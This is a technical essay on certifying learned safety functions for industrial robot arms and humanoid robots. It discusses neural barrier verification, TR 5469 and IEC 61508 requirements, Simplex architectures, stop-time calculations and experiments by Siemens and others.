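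In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a much larger system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 states, in 13 minutes. Their method requires a monotone system, in which raising any state or input never lowers a later state, so the verifier needs to check only the corners of each box. Traffic networks can behave like this, but a robot arm generally does not, because speeding up one joint can push another backwards. Alavi and colleagues note that engineers can embed other systems in larger monotone ones, but their tests do not include an arm.

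Yarbrough and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A six-joint arm has twelve states, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting any for the worker. Splitting each state's range into ten gives 10¹² boxes. In their slowest proof, Vertovec and colleagues checked about 1,400 regions a second on an old desktop computer. At that rate, checking all the boxes would take over 20 years. Selective splitting and faster hardware would shorten this, but engineers still have good reason to keep the number of inputs small.

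In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) put a formally verified safety network on a physical RoboRacer autonomous racing car. At each step, the filter predicts the state the driving program's command would lead to. If that state lies outside the proved safe set, a conventional backup controller takes over. The car had no safety violations on a real circuit new to it.

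### From the model to the real arm

A proof about h applies to the example arm only if the real arm behaves no worse than the model, the measured state is accurate to within a known error, the verifier is sound, and the safety processor computes the function that the verifier checked.

The weakest assumption in much of the research is that the model matches the real system. Clement and colleagues verify their safe set against a network that imitates the car under its backup controller, and their guarantee holds only if the car matches that network exactly throughout the safe set. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) similarly replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small trained network. Alavi and colleagues' proof applies only to the system their simulator represents.

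Measured worst-case stopping data are already accepted in functional safety, and an engineer can build them into the proof. If the real arm brakes at 2.0 metres per second squared, the engineer might verify the barrier function with 1.8. The two slopes must then rise to about 0.28 and 0.56, and the required distance at 1 metre per second grows from 0.30 to 0.42 metres. The small model also assumes that braking starts at once, so the arm's reaction time of 0.15 seconds adds another 0.15 metres at that speed. Regular brake tests would show whether 1.8 is still a safe assumption.

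A proof about the full motion of an arm needs more than the stopping values these tests give for a few speeds, payloads and postures. Wei and colleagues add a disturbance to the equations of motion and assume a known limit on its size in every state. The proof holds for the real arm if the combined effect of friction, flexing joints and payload errors stays within that limit. The safety standards have no routine test that would establish such a limit across twelve state variables.

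Switching to a heavier part can invalidate a model. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) handles changing loads and wind on aerial robots by learning the disturbance during operation and widening the margin while the estimate is uncertain. The guarantee holds with a stated probability and relies on assumptions about how smoothly the system changes. For a safety function in the example cell, a fixed worst-case payload would be easier to justify, because the safety controller can block operation when the part is too heavy.

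### Measurement, verifier and code

Functional safety already has a suitable method for handling errors in the measured state. The separation formula includes allowances for errors in the positions of the person and the robot, and a barrier function can do the same. If the distance may be wrong by 2 centimetres and the speed by 0.05 metres per second, then with the steeper slope of 0.56, h may be wrong by up to about 5 centimetres, and the controller should subtract that amount from h. Safety-rated encoders and scanners have specified tolerances that can be used in this calculation, but a learned estimate of a person's speed or next movement has no comparable worst-case figure.

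Rounding errors can make a verifier unsound. In the corrected example, the left-hand side of the barrier condition is exactly zero at two points on the edge of the safe set, so a rounding error there could make an invalid network pass. Requiring the condition to hold by a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error prevents this. Programming errors can also make a verifier unsound. Yarbrough and colleagues report that a competing tool gave incorrect results when many of the boundaries between linear pieces met at one point, as they do in their Lyapunov networks.

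IEC 61508-3 lists formal proof among its verification techniques and sets requirements for the software tools that developers rely on. However, the verifiers described here are research programs and lack the documented development and history of use that an assessor would look for. A manufacturer could reduce its dependence on any one verifier by having a second, independently written program check every box. Checking the boxes is much easier than finding them, since the checker does not have to decide where to split.

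The last premise is that the processor runs the same function that was proved correct. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, lists some of the tools used between the trained network and the processor, including a machine learning framework, a model description language, a graph compiler and a machine-code compiler. Any of them may change the function slightly by reordering calculations or storing the weights with fewer digits. The code also acts only at intervals. At 500 cycles a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 millimetres between decisions, and the margin has to cover that distance.

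Conventional safety software faces the same problem with compilers, and developers test the compiled program against its specification. Such tests cover only a tiny share of a large network's inputs, but a small network may allow a complete comparison. The three-input network described earlier has about six million input combinations if the safety controller first rounds distance, speed and payload to fixed steps. At 1,000 evaluations a second, the safety processor itself could test them all in 100 minutes. Because the controller rounds every measurement, the network never receives an untested value between steps. To err on the side of caution, the controller must round distances down and speeds and payloads up.

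### The strongest case for a certificate

The best candidate is therefore a small frozen network whose few inputs come from safety-rated sensors, verified against a conservative model and tested on the processor that will run it. Each premise then has the kind of evidence that assessors already know. The network could also fill the empty row in the emergency-stop calculation. Its PFHd would come from the safety controller's hardware, as with ordinary safety software, and the proof and tests would replace much of the line-by-line review.

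TR 5469 says in its introduction that a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete where a known scientific relationship connects the main parameters, and that engineers can then show that it is compatible with functional safety requirements. Braking distance is an example, because physics explains well how it depends on speed, mass and braking force.

A partial proof may still be useful if the verifier cannot decide every region. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides the inputs of a small safety module into a certified region and an uncertified one. In the certified region, the robot carries out the module's action directly. Elsewhere, a shield checks the action and can replace it. In the example cell, the safety controller could stop the arm whenever the state entered an undecided box. This would lose production time but would not depend on an unproved output.

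An engineer can also replace the network with a lookup table. Suppose the network has learned the stopping distance for each combination of 200 speeds and 100 payloads. A program can calculate an upper bound on the network's output for each combination, round it up to the next centimetre and store it in the table. The table holds 20,000 two-byte numbers, or 40 kilobytes. The safety controller looks up the required distance and compares it with the measured one.

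A reviewer can check that no entry in the table is below the worst measured stopping distance and that the entries never fall as speed or payload rises. The code that reads the table is a few lines long. The barrier function from the example is simpler still. With the cautious deceleration, the required distance before allowances is 0.28v up to 0.5 metres per second, and 0.14 + 0.56(v − 0.5) above that speed.

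Extraction becomes impractical as networks grow. Yarbrough and colleagues' function for a pendulum has 37 linear pieces, which an engineer could print on a page or two. Their function for the two-joint arm has about 3,000, so a reviewer would depend on a program to check them. A network with five inputs and 300 hidden units, from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, has almost 40,000 pieces, and a list of that many formulas is no easier to understand than the network's weights.

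### Whether the certified function is still learned

Only the frozen network is still a learned constraint, because a trained model computes the limit on the arm. With the table or the formula, conventional code computes the limit, and machine learning is used only to develop the safety function. TR 5469 classifies this use as usage level B, and a table or formula that engineers can review completely as Technology Class I.

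In all three cases, the certificate would depend little on the training. An assessor would accept the same proof for a function drawn by hand. Learning would have helped to find the function, which can be a contribution in itself. Yarbrough and colleagues tested a two-state system that provably has no global polynomial Lyapunov function. Their program trained and verified a network with 16 hidden units for it in about 8 seconds, though only over a limited range of states. A learned function may also permit more motion than a cautious hand-derived one.

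The arm would lose the ability to adapt this constraint to its own experience. Proof might restore some of that ability, because repeating a proof takes much less time than building a new operating record. A verifier that takes 143 seconds could check each night's new weights, which would be installed only if they passed, whereas millions of test hours would have to start again. Checking updates this way fits the Machinery Regulation's ban on dangerous changes during learning better than installing them unchecked.

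The verifier would then be part of the machine's protection, and an assessor would have to examine it along with the model of the arm and the procedure for installing weights. TR 5469 accepts only offline learning for safety functions, so a more realistic first use would be to send the new weights to engineers for approval, with the automatic proof as part of their evidence.

### Why a camera-based critic is different

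A critic that reads camera images cannot be proved correct this way, because the proof must start from a complete definition of the unsafe set. "Distance below zero" is such a definition in the braking example, but labelled images of workers in danger do not specify which other images are unsafe.

The barrier condition also requires a model of how the state changes after each command. If the state is an image, the model would have to predict how every pixel changes as the arm, the worker and the shadows move. Nakamura and colleagues trained such a model on compressed images for the bag-lifting task. A proof based on this model would apply only to the predicted images, so the real bag could still spill if the predictions were wrong.

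The number of inputs rules out the box method as well, since even a 640 by 480 greyscale image gives the network 307,200 inputs. Verifiers can prove that a network's output stays the same under small changes to one image. But if the network fails to detect a kneeling worker in that image, the proof shows only that it will also fail in the slightly altered versions.

An engineer might instead use one network to estimate the worker's position from the image and then apply a verified barrier function to the estimate. The proof would be sound, but the safety claim would depend on the accuracy of the estimate. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot controllers, describes a method that bounds the error of a learned perception module with high probability, but only in a trusted region near the training data. Establishing that probability for a particular factory takes statistical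 evidence, so the manufacturer would still have to count hours or staged entries.

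## Independence: learned constraints above a certified layer

A camera-based critic without that evidence can still run in the example cell if a certified layer protects the worker independently of the critic. That layer must stop the arm in time whatever the learned software does, even if the software freezes, sends random commands or performs worse after a night's training.

### What independence requires

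In the final draft of IEC 61508-1, IEC (1997) lists five conditions that protective systems must meet before an engineer may treat them as independent. It also requires a control system outside the safety system to be "separate and independent" from it, and the same five conditions make a useful checklist for that:

| Condition | How the example cell can meet it |
|---|---|
| Totally different approaches to the same result | The critic scores images, while the safety controller compares a measured distance with a limit |
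| Different types of equipment | A camera and graphics processor for the critic, a laser scanner and safety controller for the certified layer |
| No shared part or service whose failure would make all the systems fail dangerously | Separate sensors and processors (a shared power supply is acceptable if the arm stops when it fails) |
| No shared operating, maintenance or test procedures | Different people configure the training and the safety controller, from separate measurements |
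| Physical separation | Separate cabinets and cables |

A design that misses one of these conditions needs an analysis showing that joint failures are rare enough compared with the overall safety target.

Shared procedures are easy to overlook. Suppose the integrator believes that the heaviest part weighs 2 kilograms and uses that figure both to train the critic and to look up the stopping distance for the safety controller. If a 5-kilogram part arrives, both systems will underestimate the distance the arm needs to stop, even though they share no hardware.

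The learned task controller must also be unable to change the safety parameters, directly or indirectly. It may read the current speed limit so that it can stay below it. Some safety sensors can switch between stored arrangements of protective zones. If the controller selects the arrangement, it can in effect shrink the protected area without altering any stored value. The selection should instead come from a safety-rated input, such as a monitored position switch.

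*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that isolates a neural network from safety software on the same chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, runs the neural network on Linux in one virtual machine. The other handles the sensors and motor commands and runs a safety monitor and a simple backup controller. The hypervisor also reserves memory bandwidth so that the neural network's workload cannot delay the monitor. If the neural network's output arrives late, the monitor can switch to the backup controller.

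Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a pendulum and a wheeled rover. They note that separate computers can be impractical where size, weight and power are limited, but those limits rarely affect an arm bolted to a factory floor. Computers in two separate cabinets are also easier to defend to an assessor, who would want an analysis of joint failures for a single chip because it has a common power supply and can overheat as a whole.

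### One approach by the worker, layer by layer

Suppose a certified laser scanner has replaced the example cell's light curtain, so the arm can keep working while the worker is at a distance. The safety controller applies speed and separation monitoring (SSM) with the values used earlier, so at 1 metre per second the arm needs 1.48 metres of separation.

The worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, wearing grey overalls that barely stand out from the floor in the camera image. The critic's training data included no such overalls, and it gives the scene a low danger score. The scanner measures the distance to the worker's legs, and the colour of the overalls has little effect on that measurement.

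| Time | Distance | Learned policy | Learned constraint | Certified layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.78 m | Requests 1 m/s towards the worker | Low score, passes the command | Distance above 1.48 m, no action |
| 0.50 s | 1.48 m | Same request | Low score, passes the command | Limit reached, triggers the stop |
| 0.65 s | 1.09 m | Same request | Low score, passes the command | Reaction time over, braking begins |
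| 1.05 s | 0.25 m | Same request, without effect | No influence | Arm at standstill, encoders monitored |

The remaining 0.25 metres is the allowance in the separation formula. The policy and the constraint were wrong throughout, but the stop did not depend on either.

If the critic had recognised the worker at 2.78 metres, the filter could have slowed the arm or turned it back towards the conveyor. The separation would then have stayed above the distance required at each speed, so the safety controller would not have intervened. This would have saved a few seconds of production and reduced wear on the brakes.

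This gain depends on the type of certified function. A light curtain trips whenever someone reaches through it, wherever the arm is, so a learned constraint cannot reduce those stops. With SSM, the arm's speed and position partly determine whether a stop is necessary.

### The Simplex architecture

Software engineers call this kind of design a Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple and trustworthy one stands by, and a decision module switches between them. Lui Sha, who developed the idea, illustrates it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) with an example in which engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the data instead.

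A robot command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no definition of the correct command. A decision module can instead check whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. It rejects any command that might make that recovery impossible and allows all others, even pointless ones. Sha gives the practical example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range of conditions that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

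Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the rule precisely. The recoverable region R contains no unsafe state, and the simple controller keeps the system inside R from any state in it. If f(s, u) is the state one time step after command u in state s, the decision module has to hand over whenever

f(s, u) ∉ R.

For a simple controller that only brakes, with deceleration a, R contains every state in which

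v² / (2a) < d,

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The example arm at 1 metre per second needs 0.20 metres to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. Suppose the module decides every 20 milliseconds, and the complex controller could accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared during that time. The arm would travel about 2 centimetres, and its braking distance would grow by another 2. The module therefore has to hand over at about 0.24 metres, plus the distance covered during any reaction time.

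This calculation shrinks R by the most the state can change in one step, a common technique that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also describes. Phan and colleagues list two alternatives, in which the module either simulates the next step with a model of the machine or calculates every state reachable within that step. Both may let the complex controller go closer to the edge of R, but they need a model that an assessor accepts.

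SSM follows the same pattern. Braking is the simple controller, and the separation formula determines when to switch to it, allowing extra distance for a person who keeps walking. Braking is unusually easy to trust on a fixed-base robot because a stationary arm stays safe.

### TR 5469 on supervisors and monitors

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, describes three architectures for systems that contain AI: a non-AI backup, a supervisor that restricts the AI's actions to a safe subset, and several redundant AI models whose outputs the system combines. Designers can use these architectures separately or together. According to TR 5469, an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI.

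The backup may be another controller or a power cut, and a monitor decides when to use it. The monitor can check the AI's inputs for data unlike the training set, or its outputs for commands that cross a boundary. As in Simplex, the monitor has to trigger the backup while the machine can still reach a safe state despite its inertia.

A monitor may itself use AI, but the justification for the design then depends on the monitor's independence from the AI it monitors. One of TR 5469's examples is a simpler network that learns from the main network's outputs and from labelled data to predict how far to trust each output. Most of that network's independence would have to come from the labels. A critic trained in the same simulator as the example arm's policy has a similar weakness, because neither was trained on types of worker that the simulator lacks.

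TR 5469 includes barrier functions as part of a non-AI supervisor. Unlike a fixed range of permitted commands, a barrier function takes the machine's state into account, which matters for a moving machine because the same command can be harmless at low speed and dangerous at high speed. TR 5469 calls the resulting safe sets typically conservative and suggests using the barrier to trigger a conventional stabilising controller. This description fits a barrier function derived by hand, but a trained one would be an AI monitor and would need the corresponding justification.

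For redundant networks, TR 5469 recommends different development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. It accepts simulation as a way to demonstrate that the networks have no common cause of failure. That evidence is weak if the networks were all trained with the same simulator used for the demonstration.

### An industrial design for a learned arm controller

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, applied these ideas to a robot arm for Hitachi. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated arm that carries a workpiece to a target while a person enters its workspace in various ways. The motion planner was trained with reinforcement learning. The project ran from August 2024 to March 2025, according to the institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026).

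The researchers began with a list of general AI risk factors, identified those that affected the planner, and chose a protective measure for each. They placed these measures around the planner in what they call an AI Safety Envelope. Some measures protect the planner, some monitor it and some check its results. Fraunhofer IKS presents the envelope as an implementation of the architectural measures in TR 5469.

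In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together increased it more than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it, which reduced the share of completed tasks. Fraunhofer IKS judges this loss of productivity acceptable.

The method of deriving measures from risks is useful to an integrator, particularly since Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) found little earlier work on safety architectures for AI controllers in the project's scientific paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*. But the results cannot support a Performance Level. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability would be 3 in 10,000. At 20 entries an hour, that is 0.006 failures an hour, 6,000 times the limit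 for PL d. Until someone builds the envelope from safety-rated parts and assesses it, it belongs above the certified layer with the other learned constraints.

Other German researchers are working on sensing. eeNews Europe's *Fraunhofer IFF enables human collaboration with cognitive robots* reports on projection- and camera-based safety technology for robots with AI-generated movements.

### Whether the learned constraint earns numerical credit

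The learned constraint can prevent dangerous approaches, so it seems reasonable to count the ones it prevents. Whether they change the result depends on how often the certified stop has to act.

Suppose the stop fails dangerously at a rate λ, its PFHd, and that a test every τ hours would reveal the failure. A failed stop does harm only if a demand arrives before the next test. With demands at random times and an average of D per hour, the rate of hazardous events is

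λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a demand comes in time to find the stop out of order. For a stop with a PFHd of 5 × 10⁻⁷, within PL d, and one test every 6,000 operating hours, the results are:

| Demands on the stop | Probability of a demand before the next test | Hazardous events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per hour | Almost 100% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
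| 2 per hour | Almost 100% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 50 hours | 99% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 6,000 hours | 37% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 3% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

A learned constraint that prevents nine demands out of ten reduces the cell's demands from 20 an hour to two. After a dangerous failure, the next demand then comes after an average of half an hour instead of three minutes. That is still long before the test, so the hazard rate remains equal to the PFHd. The cell stops a tenth as often but still needs PL d. The argument for reducing the stop from SIL 2 to SIL 1 therefore fails in this cell, even if an assessor credits the constraint.

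With rare demands, the formula becomes approximately

D × λτ/2,

where λτ/2 is the average probability that the stop fails on demand. Halving the demand rate now halves the hazard rate. Some process plants have demands this rare, but a robot that works beside a person does not.

Even when demands are rare, IEC does not let a designer claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for the control system that causes them, unless that system is designated as safety-related. This limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 11 years of continuous running. A lower rate would fall within SIL 1, so the designer would be claiming the benefit of SIL 1 without doing the work it requires. A designer who needs a lower rate has to treat the control system as safety-related and develop it accordingly. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the same limit, as does a later IEC summary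 reproduced in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*.

To claim a failure rate at the limit, the designer needs evidence from operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database. The designer also has to identify every reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure of the control system. For a controller that changes every night, 16 hours without a dangerous failure support a claim of only about 0.19 failures an hour, about 19,000 times the limit. In any case, most demands in the example cell come from the worker walking up to the arm, which no controller can prevent.

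Multiplying a demand rate by a failure probability also assumes that changing one does not change the other. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor with its own laser sensor could trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training, recorded its crashes, and replayed each crash with the monitor active for the last two seconds.

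Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, because the remaining dangerous situations were harder for it to handle. Terrosi and colleagues also found that a training step could make the network's own driving safer but the whole vehicle less safe. For example, if the network causes 100 dangerous situations and the monitor resolves 95, five crashes remain. If training reduces the situations to 20 but the monitor resolves only 12, eight crashes remain.

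A certified separation limit is less exposed to this problem because its calculation uses worst-case stopping data and covers every command the arm can execute, so it does not depend on the controller making the same kinds of mistake as before. It still depends on the scanner having a clear view, and a controller that learns to work behind a stack of boxes could increase the share of approaches that the scanner detects late.

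Fewer stops also make the contactors last longer, but the integrator can count that benefit only if the safety controller enforces the lockout described earlier.

### Learning under fixed limits

Because the safety assessment does not credit the learned constraint with reducing risk, the constraint can change without a new assessment of the certified stop, provided it cannot affect that stop. The notes in TR 5469 permit learning during operation only on that condition. The policy can find a quicker path and the critic can adjust to the grey overalls, while the speed limit, position limits, separation formula and stopping data stay as the assessor approved them.

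Some changes that look like ordinary learning would still invalidate the approved values. If the policy learns to grip a metal sheet by one corner, the sheet may stick out 30 centimetres further. The position limit and separation distance therefore have to allow from the start for the worst possible grip, the heaviest part the arm might pick up, and the posture from which it takes longest to stop. A person has to reassess the cell if the arm gets a new gripper or moves to another bench.

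Phan and colleagues show how a neural network controller can learn from its rejected commands while the certified parts of the system remain unchanged. When their decision module hands over to the simple controller, the network keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not execute them. A simulation predicts where each proposal would have led, and the training program penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. Control returns to the network once the system is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation predicts that no further handover will occur soon.

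Learning on the real machine also provides data that a simulator lacks, and Nesti and colleagues list such learning among the benefits of their architecture. Engineers can check each change first. In a project described by idw, a German science news service, researchers test changes to a self-adapting robot on a virtual copy before using them in a real factory. Such a test may catch a policy that drops parts or stops every few minutes, but the worker's protection should not depend on it, because the virtual copy may share the simulator's errors.

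### Costs and weak points

Certified limits reduce throughput, sometimes severely, as the earlier comparison of 41 laps with 789 showed. Learning can recover part of the loss without changing the limits. Under the separation formula, the example arm may move at 0.56 metres per second when the worker is 1 metre away and at full speed from 1.48 metres. A policy that does its conveyor work while the worker is near the bench can therefore move the arm almost twice as fast because the worker is about half a metre further away. But if the worker stands within half a metre of the arm all day, no policy can make SSM productive, and the cell needs better certified sensing or a design that permits contact. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it behaves like the limiter and brings no benefit.

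The certified layer also cannot detect some hazards, such as the sharp edges and hot tools described earlier. Suppose a worker has looped one end of a lifting strap around a part and the other around one wrist. The arm can stay within every speed and distance limit and still pull the strap tight. A camera-based critic might recognise the danger, and it should be free to stop the arm. However, the cell has to be acceptable in the risk assessment without the critic, for instance because the gripper releases at a low pulling force. If no such measure exists, the integrator has to change the task or try to certify the perception.

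A policy may come to depend on the safety stop if training replaces each dangerous command with a safe one and then continues as if nothing had gone wrong. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum in this way, using two learning algorithms and a million time steps. In all 1,000 test runs, the trained controllers proposed a command from which a simple backup controller might not have recovered. When they instead penalised such commands and ended the training run safely, the controllers proposed none in the same tests.

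The remedy for the example arm is to penalize every certified stop in the training score. The risk is that the policy may learn to avoid stops by moving where the scanner detects the worker late, rather than by keeping away from the worker. The integrator should therefore remove blind spots before learning begins and check where the arm spends its time as well as the number of stops.

Sharing a sensor can make the critic and the protective stop fail together. If both relied on one camera, a dirty lens could disable both, and counting them as two layers would greatly overstate the protection. If the safety case gives the critic no credit, sharing does no harm as long as data flow only from the certified sensor to the learned software, because the stop's PFHd already includes the sensor's failures. A copy of the sensor's measurements may also improve the critic. The connection has to be physically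 or electronically one-way, so that a fault in the critic's computer cannot delay or overwrite measurements on their way to the safety controller.

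## Legged robots, for which switching off is not safe

The certified layer can always protect a worker from the example arm by opening the contactors, because the arm then stands still. Cutting the power is not a safe last resort for a walking robot, because a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

### The fail-passive gap

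Machinery safety standards assume that a machine is fail-passive, meaning that it stays safe without energy or computation, as a braked arm does. A two-legged robot is safe when it stands upright and still, but it can hold that stance only while its sensors, motors and balance software keep making small corrections. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. The balance software may be a trained network, in which case the protective stop depends on the kind of program that the certified layer is supposed to guard against.

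Braking harder stops a robot arm sooner, but it can tip a biped over. A biped can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to put that foot down in a suitable place before it can stand still. Stopping therefore takes longest when the command to stop comes mid-step, and the safety calculation has to use that case.

The case for the Simplex design, in which a simple, trustworthy controller takes over from a complex one, is also weaker for legged robots. An arm's backup controller only has to brake, but a biped's has to balance and perhaps take another step, so it may be nearly as complicated as the controller it replaces.

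The stop categories do not fit legged robots well either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare a balanced halt to category 1, but their robot keeps its power after the halt. That is closer to category 2, which the standard does not allow for an emergency stop. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling. Cutting the power afterwards is safe only if the robot has reached a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting.

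### A certified chain around an uncertified robot

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a cell to find out where certification fails. A Unitree G1 humanoid walks between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The workspace measures 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of it, and a light curtain guards the open side. If anything interrupts the curtain or someone presses the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller sends the robot a stop message by radio.

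The message uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message, adds a checksum and runs a timer called a watchdog. If no valid message arrives before the watchdog runs out, the receiver has to stop the robot. An ordinary wireless network can carry these messages because a lost connection leads to a stop.

An industrial control program on the robot receives the message and tells the walking software to halt. The program runs on the G1's standard Linux computer, which has no safety rating. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues do not count this as a safety function, because nobody has established its Performance Level, diagnostic coverage or independence.

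They break the response time down as follows:

| Step | Origin of the figure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | Data sheet | 11 ms |
| Safety input module passes on the signal | Configuration | 4 to 10 ms |
| Safety program completes a cycle | Measurement | 15 to 40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | Measurement and configuration | 30 to 39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms |
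| Robot's computer processes the message | Measurement | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | Measurement from video | 0.3 to 1.0 s |

The longest times add up to 1.12 seconds, and Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. The sum allows 39 milliseconds for the radio message. If the connection fails just as someone steps through the curtain, the robot may not react until the watchdog runs out, and the total rises to 1.27 seconds. A certified calculation would have to use this longer time. The last two steps, which cannot be certified under existing standards, make up about 90% of the 1.12 seconds.

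Ding and colleagues claim only that established methods can evaluate the curtain, the emergency stop and the fail-safe controller, and they have not yet done that calculation for the devices in this cell. They do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the complete system, because the robot's side of the chain has no figure for the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHd).

### The distance a slow stop requires

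In the light-curtain formula, S = K × T + C, a response time of 1.1 seconds adds 1.76 metres to the required distance, because a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers that far in that time. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which the formula does not account for. China's first national standards for humanoid robots take effect in April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The table uses that speed and, as in the earlier example, a curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects.

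| Distance (m) | Response of 1.1 s | Response of 1.27 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach at 1.6 m/s | 1.76 | 2.03 |
| Curtain allowance | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Robot's approach at 0.5 m/s | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Total | 2.44 | 2.80 |

The robot's share is slightly too high because it is calculated as if the robot kept its full speed until the end of the stop. Even without that share, the distance is about three times the 0.61 metres the example arm needs for a walking person.

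If the curtain stood at the edge of the Siemens workspace, a distance of 2.44 metres would leave the robot 0.56 metres of the longer side to work in, or none of the shorter side. The curtain therefore has to stand well outside the area where the robot works. Ding and colleagues also restrict the robot's route and commanded speed, but these restrictions work only if the uncertified walking software follows them.

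These distances hold only if the robot stays on its feet. If a robot 1.3 metres tall topples towards the curtain, its head lands about 1.3 metres beyond its feet.

### Twelve lost connections

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the fail-safe controller. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its cable and stopped the controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

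Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of its walking robot, Digit, that had its safety controller outside the robot. When communication failed, the robot fell. The company later put a safety controller on board.

Even with no falls in twelve trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of falling is 22%. If the four kinds of failure differ enough to count separately, the limit for each kind, based on three trials, is 63%. At 20 stops an hour, PL d would allow one failed stop in 20 million.

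The trials also did not involve anyone walking through the curtain. Ding and colleagues plan such tests during walking, picking and dropping, with 20 to 30 trials for each of eight scenarios. Even 240 stops without a fall would reduce the upper limit only to about 1.2%. The tests will be most useful for finding the gait phases and tasks in which stopping takes longest.

### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

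Since a biped cannot stop safely from every state, it would help to know when it is about to enter a state from which it can't. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to estimate this. For the current state x, it predicts

V(x) is the probability that, if the robot begins to stop now, it will reach a stable stance within a time limit without falling, making a forbidden collision or overextending a joint.

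The value V(x) depends on the controller that carries out the stop, which was also trained. The monitor triggers the stop when V(x) falls below a threshold. The threshold needs a margin because a stop that begins after the robot has lost its balance is too late.

The training data came from a G1 that took objects from a conveyor cart, carried them to another area and released them. Sun and colleagues recorded the robot's states, loaded them into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and used the outcome as its label. Most states are easy to stop from and add little to the network's training, so the program sampled more densely from the parts of each run where the network made large errors.

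| Test | Stoppable states classified correctly | Unstoppable states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 12,564 evenly sampled states | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Simulation, 7,339 states with targeted sampling | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| Five new runs of the real robot | 70.0% | 94.1% |

Targeted sampling thus achieved similar accuracy with about 40% less data. In another simulated test, however, higher floor friction reduced the monitor's accuracy on unstoppable states from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tipped over when its feet could no longer slip slightly. A new floor covering could have the same effect in a factory.

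The real-robot result is weaker evidence than it seems. The labels came from simulated stops that began in the recorded states, so the test does not show whether the physical robot would have stayed up. In most of the unstoppable states, the problem also had little to do with balance. Typically, the robot's feet stayed in place but its upper body hit something as it moved to the resting posture.

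Sun and colleagues argue that an accuracy above 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, but SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands only for functions that rarely have to act. For a robot that works near people, the relevant measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFHd). If the robot entered one unstoppable state an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, the monitor would miss 0.006 an hour, 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit. That figure leaves out computer faults and differences between the simulator and the factory. At the cautious threshold, the monitor would also raise a false alarm in 38% of the stoppable states.

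Three of the researchers behind the monitor also worked on the later Siemens study, which does not treat such a monitor as a sufficient basis for a PFHd. The monitor may prevent many falls, but it does not count toward the robot's PFHd.

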